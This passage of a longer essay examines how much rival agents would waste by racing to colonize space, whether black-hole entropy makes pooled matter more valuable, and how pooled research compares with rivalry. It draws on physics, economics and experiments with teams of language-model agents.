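Whether racers would burn a large part of space depends on what they could buy with it, and speed is the obvious candidate. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how speed depends on fuel for a civilization with the best technology that physics allows. Suppose a group has a mass *R*, makes a fraction *f* of it into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The energy available is (1 − *f*)*Rc*², where *c* is the speed of light. Getting the probes up to speed takes (*γ* − 1)*fRc*², where *γ* is the factor by which time slows down for a moving probe, equal to 1 at rest and growing without limit near the speed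 of light. Setting the two energies equal gives *γ* = 1/*f*, and the speed is

$$v = c\sqrt{1 - f^2}$$

| Mass burned as fuel | Speed | Years to travel a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.436*c* | 2.29 billion |
| 50% | 0.866*c* | 1.155 billion |
| 90% | 0.995*c* | 1.005 billion |
| 99% | 0.99995*c* | 1.00005 billion |

If the group burns 99% of its resources instead of 90%, it has a tenth as many probes, and they arrive 5 million years sooner on a trip of about a billion years. These travel times ignore the expansion of the universe.

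Other limits apply before a group gets that far. A probe that uses rockets to slow down on arrival must carry the fuel. With a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light, a probe traveling at 0.87*c* must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload, and at 0.995*c* almost 20 times as much. With a fusion rocket, the factor at 0.87*c* is about 64,000. A probe might instead brake against magnetic fields or, on a very long trip, let the expansion of the universe slow it. At high speed, interstellar hydrogen also hits the probe like a particle beam, and a grain of dust explodes on impact. By Sandberg's estimate, a cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at *γ* = 12, while a thin rod could survive up to about *γ* = 96. Heavier shields help, but at some point extra resources stop adding speed.

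Racers would also need little fuel compared with the resources they could reach. One solar system's mass could send more than five million kilograms of probes towards each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at about 0.96*c*. Faster launches need more energy, and the volume of space a group must harvest grows in proportion to that energy, so the radius of that volume grows only as the cube root of the energy. Even at speeds so high that the universe's faint background radiation would damage the probe, the radius is only 464 times what a launch at 0.87*c* requires. Sandberg concluded that racing for speed would use a very small part of the space the racers could reach.

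When two groups start from the same place at the same time, Sandberg found that the richer one can beat the poorer one everywhere. For each probe the poorer group sends, the richer one sends its own to the same target and uses its extra resources to make it slightly faster. This works even if the poorer group concentrates on a few good targets, but the richer group has to know what its rival is doing. The poorer group therefore has a reason to hide its plans or launch early in secret, even though it can't call the probes back. If both sides can see each other's resources and launches, the poorer group may not bother to race at all, and the contest wastes very little. Rivals that are equally rich or that hide their plans have more reason to keep spending.

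A richer group can still lose the race if it heads straight for the target. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes directly to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83*c*, which takes 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 0.55*c* and would need 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby space and uses the material there for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. Early in a race, groups therefore gain more by collecting resources than by using what they have on a single launch.

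### Secure claims and the value of being first

Sandberg assumed that nobody can take a resource once someone has claimed it. An owner that can turn matter into energy could destroy what it holds rather than let an invader have it, and the invader would have spent its own resources for nothing. Both Sandberg's model and Hanson's 2008 essay combine this defense dominance with a race for unclaimed resources.

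A small calculation shows how much secure possession can intensify such a race. Suppose the first of two agents to reach a star keeps it with probability *h*, and otherwise the latecomer takes it. Arriving first is worth *h* of the star and arriving second is worth 1 − *h*, so the agents are racing only for the difference, 2*h* − 1. By the contest formula, they will burn

$$\frac{r}{2}(2h - 1)$$

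of the star's value. With *r* at 1, that is 10% if the first arrival keeps the star 60% of the time, 40% if it keeps it 90% of the time and 50% if its claim is completely secure. If *h* is one half, arriving first brings no advantage and nobody hurries.

These figures count against the argument that merging has little to offer under defense dominance. As defenses get stronger, merging saves less by avoiding war but more by avoiding a race. If *r* is tiny, though, both savings are small when defenses are strong. The figures also leave out what the agents would lose by fighting over the star, so they don't mean that weak defenses are better overall.

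### More ships instead of faster ones

Greenblatt's argument for a tiny *r* is similar to Sandberg's. In the exchange with Dai in spring 2026, Greenblatt thought that agents could use a very small fraction of their resources to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help them. Greenblatt expected that even agents that didn't negotiate would burn only a small fraction, but had not studied the question closely and was not very confident.

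Dai first replied by quoting an argument, generated by a language model, that racers would have to turn almost all their local matter into propulsion because the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light. The energy does rise that way, but racers wouldn't necessarily want to spend it. Going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c* takes about three and a half times as much energy and shortens the trip by 0.9%. Going on to 0.9999*c* more than triples the energy again and shortens the trip by 0.09%. Another participant made a similar objection and added that most of the reachable matter lies between the starting point and the far edge. By the time a colony in between has slowed down and begun to collect energy, the front may be too far away to catch.

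Dai agreed that the argument about speed wasn't conclusive and offered a better one. Once probes are close to the speed limit, a racer can send more colony ships, and warships to escort them. Sandberg's report found little waste from speed, but it had already noted that very large numbers of probes could in principle use up any amount of resources. It gave two situations in which sending them would be rational. One is a trip so dangerous that only a huge number of probes would make it likely that one arrives. The other is a race between rivals already at the speed limit, where each extra probe is like a lottery ticket. If each agent's chance of winning is proportional to the number of tickets it buys, the lottery is exactly a contest with *r* = 1.

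How far this applies depends on what the extra ships can do after the first one lands. If a new colony is safe from the moment it arrives, a second wave of ships is useful only as insurance against accidents and bad luck on the way. Hanson assumed only that a colony is safe once it is moderately developed. Before then, whoever has more ships nearby might take the star, so everyone has a reason to send a fleet. There could therefore be wasteful fights over new colonies even if established ones have strong defenses.

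A reply in the same discussion, apparently by the philosopher Toby Ord, took a middle position. Ord had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources. After looking into the question, Ord lowered the probability to about 30%. If "most" means at least half, the expected loss is still at least 15%.

One reason for the change was that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost, which could be less than a millionth. For instance, colonists might use only the starlight that reaches them during the race. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, and in that time a star like the Sun gives off about a hundred-thousandth of the light it will ever produce. Over its whole life it turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light, so a race that used only starlight would consume very little of the galaxy's matter. Ord also doubted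 that racers could quickly release the energy a star would normally give off over billions of years. Dai thought they might, by feeding matter to small black holes and collecting the radiation that physicists expect such holes to emit.

The waste also depends on the number of steps. Suppose colonists burn everything they hold to reach the next layer of space, so only the outermost layer survives. If each step doubles the radius of the settled region, the last layer contains seven eighths of the volume and the race burns one eighth. If each step adds only 1% to the radius, the last layer contains about 3% of the volume and the race burns the other 97%. Ord thought that probes could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, which would also leave little time for selection to produce Hanson's reckless colonists. Settlement between galaxies might take more hops. Hanson's 2008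 essay assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage, while Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong described how a civilization could launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Dai suggested that direct flights might stop being competitive beyond about ten times the distance between neighboring galaxies, which would leave intermediate colonies with plenty of targets worth racing for.

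Ord thought overall that nobody has a strong argument either way, and that seems right. The physics of speed points to a low value of *r*, and to losses well under 1%. Losses would be large only if racers can burn stars quickly and either fleets help to win new colonies or the front advances by many short hops. None of these seems impossible, so compared with no coordination, the gain from ending the race could be anything from negligible to more than half of what the agents could have had.

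### Rivals that don't mind the waste

All of these estimates treat burned resources as a loss to the agent that burned them, which isn't true for agents that want only to grow and consume. In a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, imagined a race between such agents, which he called "Locusts", and "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. He asked how much the Eudaimonians would lose by caring about something other than speed.

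Shulman argued that the race would waste almost nothing. The Eudaimonians can wait to create the lives they want until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies, so they can expand about as fast as the Locusts. Their probes have to carry instructions for this later stage, but any probe already needs enormous amounts of technical and astronomical data, along with engines, shields and factories. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow a probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the random variation in the distances between stars. Computers can also check their copies for errors, so the instructions needn't drift towards the Locusts' goals as genes might.

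A delay of a trillionth matters little because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach, and the race ends when the reachable ones run out. If space went on forever, the delay would matter, because the Locusts would eventually surround their rivals. Hanson commented that the plan could work if the Eudaimonians were patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else at first, which would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

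In effect, Shulman was arguing that the strategy-stealing assumption holds in this race. That protects the Eudaimonians' share of the resources, but it doesn't prevent waste, because they have to copy the Locusts' burning. Shulman's example was colonists behind the front who take apart whole solar systems to build rockets, for a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up. The Eudaimonians would do such things as long as they expected to gain more than they burned, and would stop well before the last galaxies were full. How much they had burned by then would depend on the same physics as before.

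The Eudaimonians would gladly agree to end this race, but the Locusts might not. Other rivals can also be hard to satisfy. In Corchón's survey, an agent that values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its rival does better by racing than by accepting half of it, if they face the same costs and *r* is 1. An agent that values the prize three times as highly would win three quarters of it in a race. Both sides would still gain from a deal that gave that agent the same three quarters without a race, because each would keep resources that it values and would otherwise burn.

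There may be no such saving to share with a Locust, because it doesn't regret what it burns. Carlsmith extended the point to arms races, which a locust-like agent would have no reason to end if it liked building weapons for their own sake. He compared cooperating with such an agent to cooperating with a program that always defects. Whether there is a saving depends on what exactly the Locust values. A Locust that wants to hold as much territory as possible also loses when two fleets waste their fuel on the same star, so it might accept a boundary. If it wants only to burn resources quickly, a merger could give it more to burn but would not prevent anything it regards as waste.

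Even if nobody had such values at the start, Hanson's selection process could produce colonists who behave that way. Carlsmith described a similar pressure, in which an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may have an advantage over one that values it only as a means.

This would have to be prevented early in the expansion. In Hanson's 2008 essay, the center can restrain colonists who break away while it is still growing quickly, because it can send richer and more advanced expeditions after them. That threat weakens as its growth slows. Once enough colonists with different habits are moving away fast enough, nobody behind them can reward or punish them effectively. Sandberg found little waste from speed but gave a similar warning. If distant colonies lose contact before anyone has set good ground rules, they may fight, or use up their resources long before they would be most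 valuable. Sandberg and two colleagues had estimated that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰, a far greater loss than the fuel that probes burn on the way.

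## Does matter yield more when it is pooled?

Ending a race saves matter that the racers would have used up. Dai has also argued that agents could get more out of the matter they already own by putting it all in one place. If the yield of matter grows with the square of its mass, two owners with equal amounts can double their combined yield by pooling, however well each can defend its own share.

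### Why a civilization has to dump entropy

Entropy is, loosely, a measure of disorder, and its total never goes down. Negentropy is the gap between the entropy a system has and the most it could have. Once the gap closes, the system can't do any more useful work. As Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala (2016) explain in *Life under a black sun*, life on Earth depends on a cold sky as much as on a hot Sun. The Earth absorbs sunlight at about 6,000 K and sends out about 20 times as many photons at about 300 K. The outgoing light carries away the entropy that living things produce.

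Computers have the same problem. Erasing one bit of memory at temperature *T* releases heat of at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's limit. A computer can in principle avoid it for most steps by making them reversible, but Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that it still has to erase bits to correct errors and to clear memory for reuse.

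Erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, so *the ultimate refrigerator* (Dai, 1997) suggests cooling computers with black holes. Deep space is at about 3 K, while a black hole with the Sun's mass radiates only faintly, at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K. Erasing a bit with the black hole as the coolant would therefore take about 50 million times less energy than in deep space.

Hanson replied two days later that the resource that matters is negentropy rather than temperature, because erasing a bit uses up one bit of negentropy at any temperature. But he agreed that advanced civilizations would want black holes, because they are by far the largest source of negentropy.

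### The square law

A black hole of mass *M* has temperature and entropy

$$T = \frac{\hbar c^3}{8\pi G k M} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{4\pi G k}{\hbar c}\,M^2$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. The second formula follows from the first. Adding a little energy to anything raises its entropy by that energy divided by its temperature. A hole gets colder as it gets heavier, so each extra kilogram adds more entropy than the last one did, and the total grows with the square of the mass. For ordinary matter, the maximum entropy grows only in proportion to mass.

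Astronomers have observed something like this in the collision of two black holes of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses, reported in *GW250114* (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2025). A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. The measured masses and spins imply that the final horizon had about 1.6 times the combined area of the original two. It would have had twice the area if no mass had been lost and the new hole didn't spin. But the collision radiated away about three solar masses, and a spinning hole has a smaller horizon than a non-spinning one of the same mass.

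In 2009, Dai used the square law to pose a problem of fair division. Suppose Alice owns 3 units of mass and Bob owns 2, in units where a black hole of mass *M* can take in *M*² bits of entropy. They can dispose of 3² + 2² = 13 bits if they use separate black holes, and 5² = 25 bits if they share one. If *n* owners each have mass *m*, separate black holes can take in *nm*² bits in total and a shared one can take in (*nm*)², so pooling multiplies the total by *n*.

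Unequal owners gain less. If one owns 99 units and another owns 1, pooling raises the total from 9,802 to 10,000, or about 2%.

### Dividing the pool

Dai proposed dividing the 25 bits by the Shapley value, a standard rule from the game theory of coalitions. Each owner's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the owners could join one at a time.

| Order | Alice adds | Bob adds |
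|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 9 | 16 |
| Bob, then Alice | 21 | 4 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

The general case is just as simple. If an owner with mass *m*ᵢ joins a pool that already has mass *P*, it adds

$$(P + m_i)^2 - P^2 = m_i^2 + 2m_iP$$

Each other owner joins before owner *i* in half of the orders, so *P* is on average half of everyone else's mass, (*M* − *m*ᵢ)/2, where *M* is now the total. Substituting this gives *m*ᵢ² + *m*ᵢ(*M* − *m*ᵢ) = *m*ᵢ*M*, so each owner's share of the bits equals its share of the matter. No owner gets less than the *m*ᵢ² it could get alone. An owner with 1% of the matter gets 100 times as much as it would alone, while one with 99% gets only about 1% more, so the large owner might hold out for better terms.

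The Shapley value happens to match proportional division under the square law, where pooling creates an extra 2*AB* bits and both rules give each owner *AB* of them. Under a cubic law, the extra is 3*A*²*B* + 3*AB*². The Shapley value still splits it evenly, but proportional division gives more to the larger owner. Alice and Bob would then have 125 bits together, of which Alice would get 72 under the Shapley value and 75 under proportional division.

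In the cubic case, owners can also manipulate the Shapley value. Suppose Alice has 4 units, Bob has 2 and Eve has none. Bob's share of the 216 bits is 80. If Alice first gives half of her mass to Eve, each of them has 2 units and Bob gets 72, so Alice and Eve have taken 8 bits from Bob without adding anything. This doesn't work under the square law, because Bob's share depends only on his mass and the total.

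### The cost of moving matter

So far the matter has moved for free. Suppose that only a fraction *f* of it survives the trip to a common hole. With *n* equal owners, pooling then yields *f*²*M*², compared with *M*²/*n* apart, so it pays only if

$$f > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Two owners can afford to lose 29% of their matter on the way, and a hundred owners can afford to lose 90%.

Within a galaxy these losses might be small. Over longer distances, matter has to outrun the expansion of the universe. Sandberg and colleagues calculated what a supercluster of galaxies could collect from outside if colonists traveled out at nearly the speed of light and sent the matter home by perfectly efficient rockets. About 7.7% of the reachable mass would arrive, which is still about 2,700 times what the supercluster started with. At that rate of loss, pooling would yield more than keeping the matter separate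 under the square law if the matter had at least 169 equal owners. The amount collected would be about a hundred times smaller if colonists couldn't use thin gas and dark matter as fuel.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman consider colonists who turn matter into radiation and beam it back. Only an eighth of the volume inside the cosmological horizon, the distance beyond which expansion cuts off all contact, is close enough for a round trip. The stretching of space takes seven eighths of the energy sent from that volume, so 1/64 of the total arrives. By the same formula, pooling would need more than 4,096 owners to yield more.

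Civilizations might also move whole stars. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, estimated that a civilization could gather stars from several tens of megaparsecs away (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years) and raise its available energy several thousandfold. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) is more skeptical, since there is no known technology for moving stars and those like the Sun burn for only about ten billion years. It suggests that civilizations would instead move to rich clusters of galaxies, which hold the largest reservoirs of matter that gravity can keep together. Such clusters are probably the natural limit on pooling. If somebody already lives near the distant stars and could use them there, the collector's gain isn't a gain from pooling.

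### A very small drain

Hanson had noticed a more serious difficulty in 1997. Black holes are so cold and small that very little radiation flows into them. Dai calculated that a shell at 1 K around a hole of one solar mass would send 6.2 watts into the hole and get rid of 6.5 × 10²³ bits per second. The hole's capacity is about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits, so filling it at this rate would take more than 10⁴⁵ years.

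Sending in energy at 1 K would also waste nearly all of the capacity, because each joule carries 16 million times less entropy than the hole gains by absorbing it. To come close to the square law, the shell has to be barely warmer than the hole. Even at twice the hole's temperature, Dai's formula gives only about a thousand bits per second. Heavier holes are colder, and the time needed to fill one efficiently grows with the cube of its mass, so owners who pooled twice as much matter would wait eight times as long. Ordinary matter can be dropped in faster, but it carries far less entropy for its mass.

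The square law is therefore an upper limit that assumes almost unlimited patience, and patient agents turn out to have something better.

### When the sky is colder than the hole

The radiation that fills space cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it will be colder than a black hole of one solar mass within 270 billion years, and colder than one of a billion solar masses after 520 billion. Once the radiation is colder than a given hole, as Opatrný and colleagues note, the place to dump heat is the sky rather than the hole.

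In 1997, before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up, Dai saw that endless cooling could undermine the idea. Patient civilizations would then do better to save their matter than to turn it into black holes. They would have practically unlimited negentropy whether or not they pooled their matter.

Dark energy, which drives the acceleration, changes this by setting a lowest temperature. The cosmological horizon emits faint radiation at about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K, according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026). An uncharged, non-rotating black hole in such a universe is never colder than that. A hole with nearly the maximum charge or spin can be colder, though absorbing heat would warm it. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) likewise finds that the minimum heat for erasing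 a bit falls as the universe expands, then levels off.

The table compares the most that one solar mass could do with each place to dump entropy, assuming perfect conversion of matter into energy.

| Where the entropy goes | Temperature | Bits erased | Twice the mass gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's sky | 2.7 K | 7 × 10⁶⁹ | 2 times as many |
| A black hole made from the matter | 6 × 10⁻⁸ K | 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 times as many |
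| The sky in the far future | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 8.5 × 10⁹⁹ | 2 times as many |

The black hole is more than 10²² times as hot as the far-future sky. Pooling matter can't make a hole as cold as the sky, because the hole would need about 6 × 10²² solar masses and wouldn't fit inside the cosmological horizon.

There is a deeper reason for this. The horizon has entropy too, and it shrinks when there is mass inside it. *de Sitter equilibrium as a fundamental framework for cosmology* (2009) explains that putting a black hole into an otherwise empty universe with dark energy lowers the total entropy, because the horizon loses more than the hole adds. The total rises again if the mass falls out through the horizon, as *De Sitter Musings* (2012) describes. So a black hole isn't the state of greatest entropy for a given amount of matter. If *S*₀ is the entropy of the empty universe's horizon and *s*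 is that of a small black hole, the shortfall is

$$\Delta S = \sqrt{S_0\,s}$$

a formula given in *Black holes in dS₃* (2022). Since *s* grows with the square of the mass, its square root grows in proportion to the mass. This shortfall is the negentropy that the matter represents. For Alice and Bob it comes to 3 + 2 = 5 units whether they pool or not, and Dai's gain disappears.

This larger sink would also have enough room for separate agents. The horizon can hold about 3 × 10¹²² *k* of entropy, while Krauss and Starkman's collectors could process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits with everything they gathered.

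Packing matter together can reduce what it yields. Sandberg and colleagues considered a civilization of fixed size that is warmed by its own waste heat. They found that the rate at which it erases bits grows only as its energy use per second raised to the three-quarters power, so using energy sixteen times as fast gives only eight times the erasures. A merged agent could avoid this by leaving its matter spread out, but then it would be using the matter much as separate owners would.

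### Does waiting pay?

All this assumes that agents can wait. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that advanced civilizations might gather resources early and then lie dormant for more than a trillion years. Their factor of 10³⁰ comes from this delay, because a joule could then power about that many times more erasures. They calculated that the mass of the Earth, used late enough, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if it were used today.

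Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected that the hypothesis ignores where else entropy can go. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium, such as hot and cold bodies side by side. A civilization can move its unwanted entropy into such matter at one bit of negentropy per bit erased, whatever the temperature of the sky. As long as it doesn't let the heat escape into space, it loses nothing by computing now. It has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to the same temperature.

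At that point patience does pay. In their model, a store of warm matter that is *x* times as hot as the sky can power

$$N = \frac{C\,(x - 1 - \ln x)}{k\ln 2}$$

erasures, where *C* is the heat needed to warm the store by one degree. If the sky is ten times colder than the store, the bracket is about 6.7, and if it is a thousand times colder, about 992. An agent that keeps using each small drop in temperature as it comes gets almost none of this later gain. Bennett and colleagues were unsure whether the advantage would survive in a more realistic model, since heat would escape ever more slowly into an emptier sky and no insulation is perfect.

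The objection seems right about when to start, but neither side's argument gives agents a reason to pool. *C* is proportional to the amount of matter, so two equal stores power exactly twice as many erasures as one, whether or not they are pooled. Where defenses are strong, each owner can also wait alone. The reply implies that unclaimed matter is more valuable, because even cold, inert material can help trap radiation for later use, so agents would have more to gain by claiming it first.

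### Values that reward size

How much agents gain from pooling also depends on what they want. Utility may grow more slowly than computation. If it grows with the square root of computation, a hundred equal owners under the square law would each get a hundred times the computation from pooling but only ten times the utility. Value can also grow faster than resources, as Sandberg and colleagues allow. Suppose two agents want the answer to the same calculation, which takes 100 units of negentropy, and each has 50. Neither gets anything it values unless they pool. Pooling helps them even if larger stocks yield no more computation per unit, but only because they want the same calculation.

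Even if the square law held in practice, the agents would need to pool only their matter, not their goals. Alice and Bob could own a black hole as shareholders own a company, with Alice entitled to 15 bits of its capacity and Bob to 10. Each could use its share for whatever it liked, and they could check each other's contributions by weighing the hole. But neither could take its matter back out if the other broke the contract.

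## How much would pooled research gain?

Knowledge is easier to pool than matter, because any number of agents can use the same discovery without using it up. If two equal agents each spend a fifth of their resources developing the same technology, a merged agent could do the work once and save a tenth of their combined resources. Strong defenses wouldn't provide this saving, since neither agent was attacking the other.

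Agents that do research separately may unknowingly try the same approach. If they keep their results secret, they have to repeat each other's work, and nobody can combine their discoveries. If they can't keep secrets, each may do too little research because the others get part of the benefit. Measures that reduce one of these last two problems tend to make the other worse, but a merged agent would have neither problem.

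### Ten teams and ten approaches

Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches, exactly one of which works, and nobody has any idea which. Ten teams can each try one. If they choose independently, each team has a 90% chance of missing the right approach, so the chance that at least one team finds it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

On average they try only 6.5 different approaches. A coordinated group gives each team its own approach and always succeeds.

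Coordination doesn't have to change what any one team is likely to do. If the group deals out the approaches at random, each team still has a 10% chance of getting any particular one, but no two teams get the same one. *MELD* (2026), which describes a system for assigning research tasks to AI agents, contains a general theorem showing that, with each agent's own probabilities fixed, a joint assignment can add value that independent choices can't.

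Better information can make independent teams do worse. Suppose everyone learns that one approach has a 19% chance of being right and the other nine have 9% each. If every team then tries the most likely approach, the group's chance of success drops from 65% to 19%. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) analyzes this kind of failure and recommends that researchers pool their beliefs but try different approaches. In its main model, using the evidence to choose those approaches works better than adding explorers who ignore it, which is a poor remedy.

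Rivals have their own reason to spread out. If the ten teams are competing for a prize and can see what the others are trying, two will take the favorite, giving each a 9.5% chance of winning. The other eight will each take a different approach with a 9% chance. A third team on the favorite would have only a 6.3% chance, so nobody wants to switch, and the group succeeds 91% of the time. In this example, most of the loss comes from not knowing what others are doing, and little comes from competition.

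Rivals may hide their results as well as their plans. Suppose A and B each discover ten different improvements, and each improvement raises output by 5%. An agent that uses only its own ten can multiply its output by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63. With all twenty, it can multiply its output by about 2.65, so sharing gives each agent 63% more output than secrecy would. Hiding failures also wastes effort, because the other agent will try the same approaches that failed.

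### Patent races

In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modeled firms racing for a patent. Each firm invests once, at the start, and a larger investment raises its chance of making the discovery in any given year. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each one invests more than would be best for society, because it ignores the loss its success would impose on the others.

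A simplified version shows how large the waste can be. Suppose a discovery is worth *V* = 100 and it costs 4 to start a research team. Each team succeeds at a rate of *λ* = 5% a year, and the agents discount the future at *ρ* = 5% a year. With *n* teams, the discovery is worth on average

$$V\,\frac{n\lambda}{n\lambda+\rho} = 100\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

at the start. A merged agent would start four teams, since a fifth would cost 4 and add only 3.3. Of two rivals, each would start six teams, because most of what a rival gains from an extra team comes from the other's chance of winning. If anyone could join the race, agents would keep starting teams until the value of the discovery was gone.

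| Who does the research | Who benefits | Teams | Average wait | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merged agent | The merged agent | 4 | 5 years | 64 |
| Two rivals | The winner | 12 | 1.7 years | 44 |
| Anyone who wants to | The winner | 24 | 0.8 years | 0 |
| Two agents | Both equally | 3 | 6.7 years | 63 |
| Ten agents | All equally | 1 | 20 years | 46 |

The race wastes resources but saves time, so merging would delay this discovery. But in one of Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 models, competing firms together spend more on research than would be best and still make less technical progress, because so many of them do the same work.

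The last two rows of the table show the opposite problem. Every agent can use the discovery no matter who makes it, so each hopes somebody else will pay for the research. The loss is almost nothing with two agents, but grows to more than a quarter of the value with ten. With thirteen or more, no agent would find it worthwhile to start even one team.

### How much of the benefit goes to others?

Real research has some of both problems. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to separate them using data on US firms. A firm can learn from others that work on similar technologies, but it can lose customers when its competitors' research succeeds. To isolate the effects of research from other things firms have in common, the researchers used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered how much research cost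 different firms. The benefits of learning outweighed the losses to competitors, and society's return on research was at least twice the return to the firm that did it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that society's return on an extra dollar of research had risen from three times the firm's own return to four times.

A ratio of 4 doesn't mean that merging would multiply the value of research by 4. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of spending, and whoever pays for the research gets a fraction 1/*k* of the benefit. It will stop spending too soon and produce only

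$$\frac{2k-1}{k^2}$$

of the net benefit that was available. This is 75% if *k* is 2 and 44% if *k* is 4. Merging would recover the rest only if everyone who benefits joined. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research helps others less, because those firms work in technological niches. In the same way, two agents that want very different things may have little use for each other's discoveries.

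Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated an average return for a whole economy, so they didn't have to trace each benefit from one firm to another. They compared the growth that research produces with what the research costs. For example, suppose a country spends 2.5% of a year's income on research, and this permanently raises its income by 1.5%. At a discount rate of 5%, the increase is worth 30% of a year's income, or 12 times the cost of the research. If research caused only half of that growth, the benefit would still be 6 times the cost. Jones and Summers adjusted their estimate for things like delays before new ideas spread and the investment needed to use them. They concluded that the benefits are many times the costs even on conservative assumptions. However, this is an average over all research, so it doesn't show how much more a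 merged agent would gain from extra research.

The balance might also differ for agents racing to claim space. Research into faster probes mostly helps one agent take stars that another would have claimed. Such agents could do too much of it and neglect work on, say, more efficient computers, which would help everyone if the designs leaked.

### Do rivals do better research?

Competition might make up for some of this waste if rivals try approaches that a single organization would overlook. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) studied when it is worth running several projects with the same aim. His model supports running parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

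For instance, suppose success is worth 100, each attempt costs 5 and the attempts succeed or fail independently. If each has an 80% chance of success, two attempts are worth making, because a third would add only 3.2 in expected value. If each has a 20% chance, seven are worth making. So some apparent duplication in research is sensible insurance against failure. But Nelson was advising a single sponsor, the US Air Force, on how many projects to pay for. His argument supports trying several approaches, which a merged agent can do as well as rivals can.

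Rivals may also work harder because they fear losing, and evidence from company mergers gives some support to this. Justus Haucap, Alexander Rasch and Joel Stiebale found that research and patenting fell substantially after drug companies in Europe merged, both at the merged companies and at their competitors. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that companies that bought drug projects were less likely to continue developing them if they overlapped with the companies' own products. They estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", made to stop a future competitor.

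This evidence probably doesn't tell us much about a merger of all the agents that matter. A company may drop a better drug because the drug would take sales from its existing one, and its profits don't include most of what patients would have gained. A merged agent exists to serve its members' goals, so it has no reason to suppress something that would serve them better. If it left some agents out and traded with them, it might well behave like the drug companies. Harder work isn't always an advantage either, as the example of the two rivals with twelve teams shows.

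### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have recently tested different ways of organizing teams of language model agents. Most of these agents share a goal, so the experiments measure the value of coordination and shared information without the effects of rivalry.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same tools and a matched computing budget. In the simplest team, several agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. In a centralized team, one agent divided up the task, checked the others' work and combined it. The table gives success rates averaged over the models, with some figures calculated from the percentage changes they reported.

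| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Working in a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The central coordinator did better than separate agents on five of the six tasks, and succeeded 46% of the time overall, compared with 37% for the separate agents. But one agent working alone did as well overall as the coordinated team. Teams helped with financial analysis because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. They did badly in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before and dividing up the work just used up the budget.

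The separate agents probably did worse than they could have, because nobody compared their answers or picked the best one. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task's problems. They tested models from 2025, and stronger models pass that level on more tasks.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) comes closer to testing pooled research. It compares a team that shared its results and discussed proposals with agents that couldn't see one another's work, giving both the same budget for experiments. In one task, the agents used five-minute training runs to improve a small language model. Five of the six isolated agents found the same first improvement within two experiments each, and such duplicates used up about a third of the budget. Some isolated agents then found different improvements but couldn't combine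 them. The team reduced the model's prediction error by 38% more than the best isolated agent did.

The team also did better than the isolated agents on three biomedical tasks. The largest difference was 0.924 to 0.435. On another task, predicting whether a drug would block a channel in the heart, the team scored 0.867 and the isolated agents scored 0.853. But the team's average over three runs of that task was also 0.853, so the difference may have been luck. Gao and colleagues ran the isolated agents only once per task.

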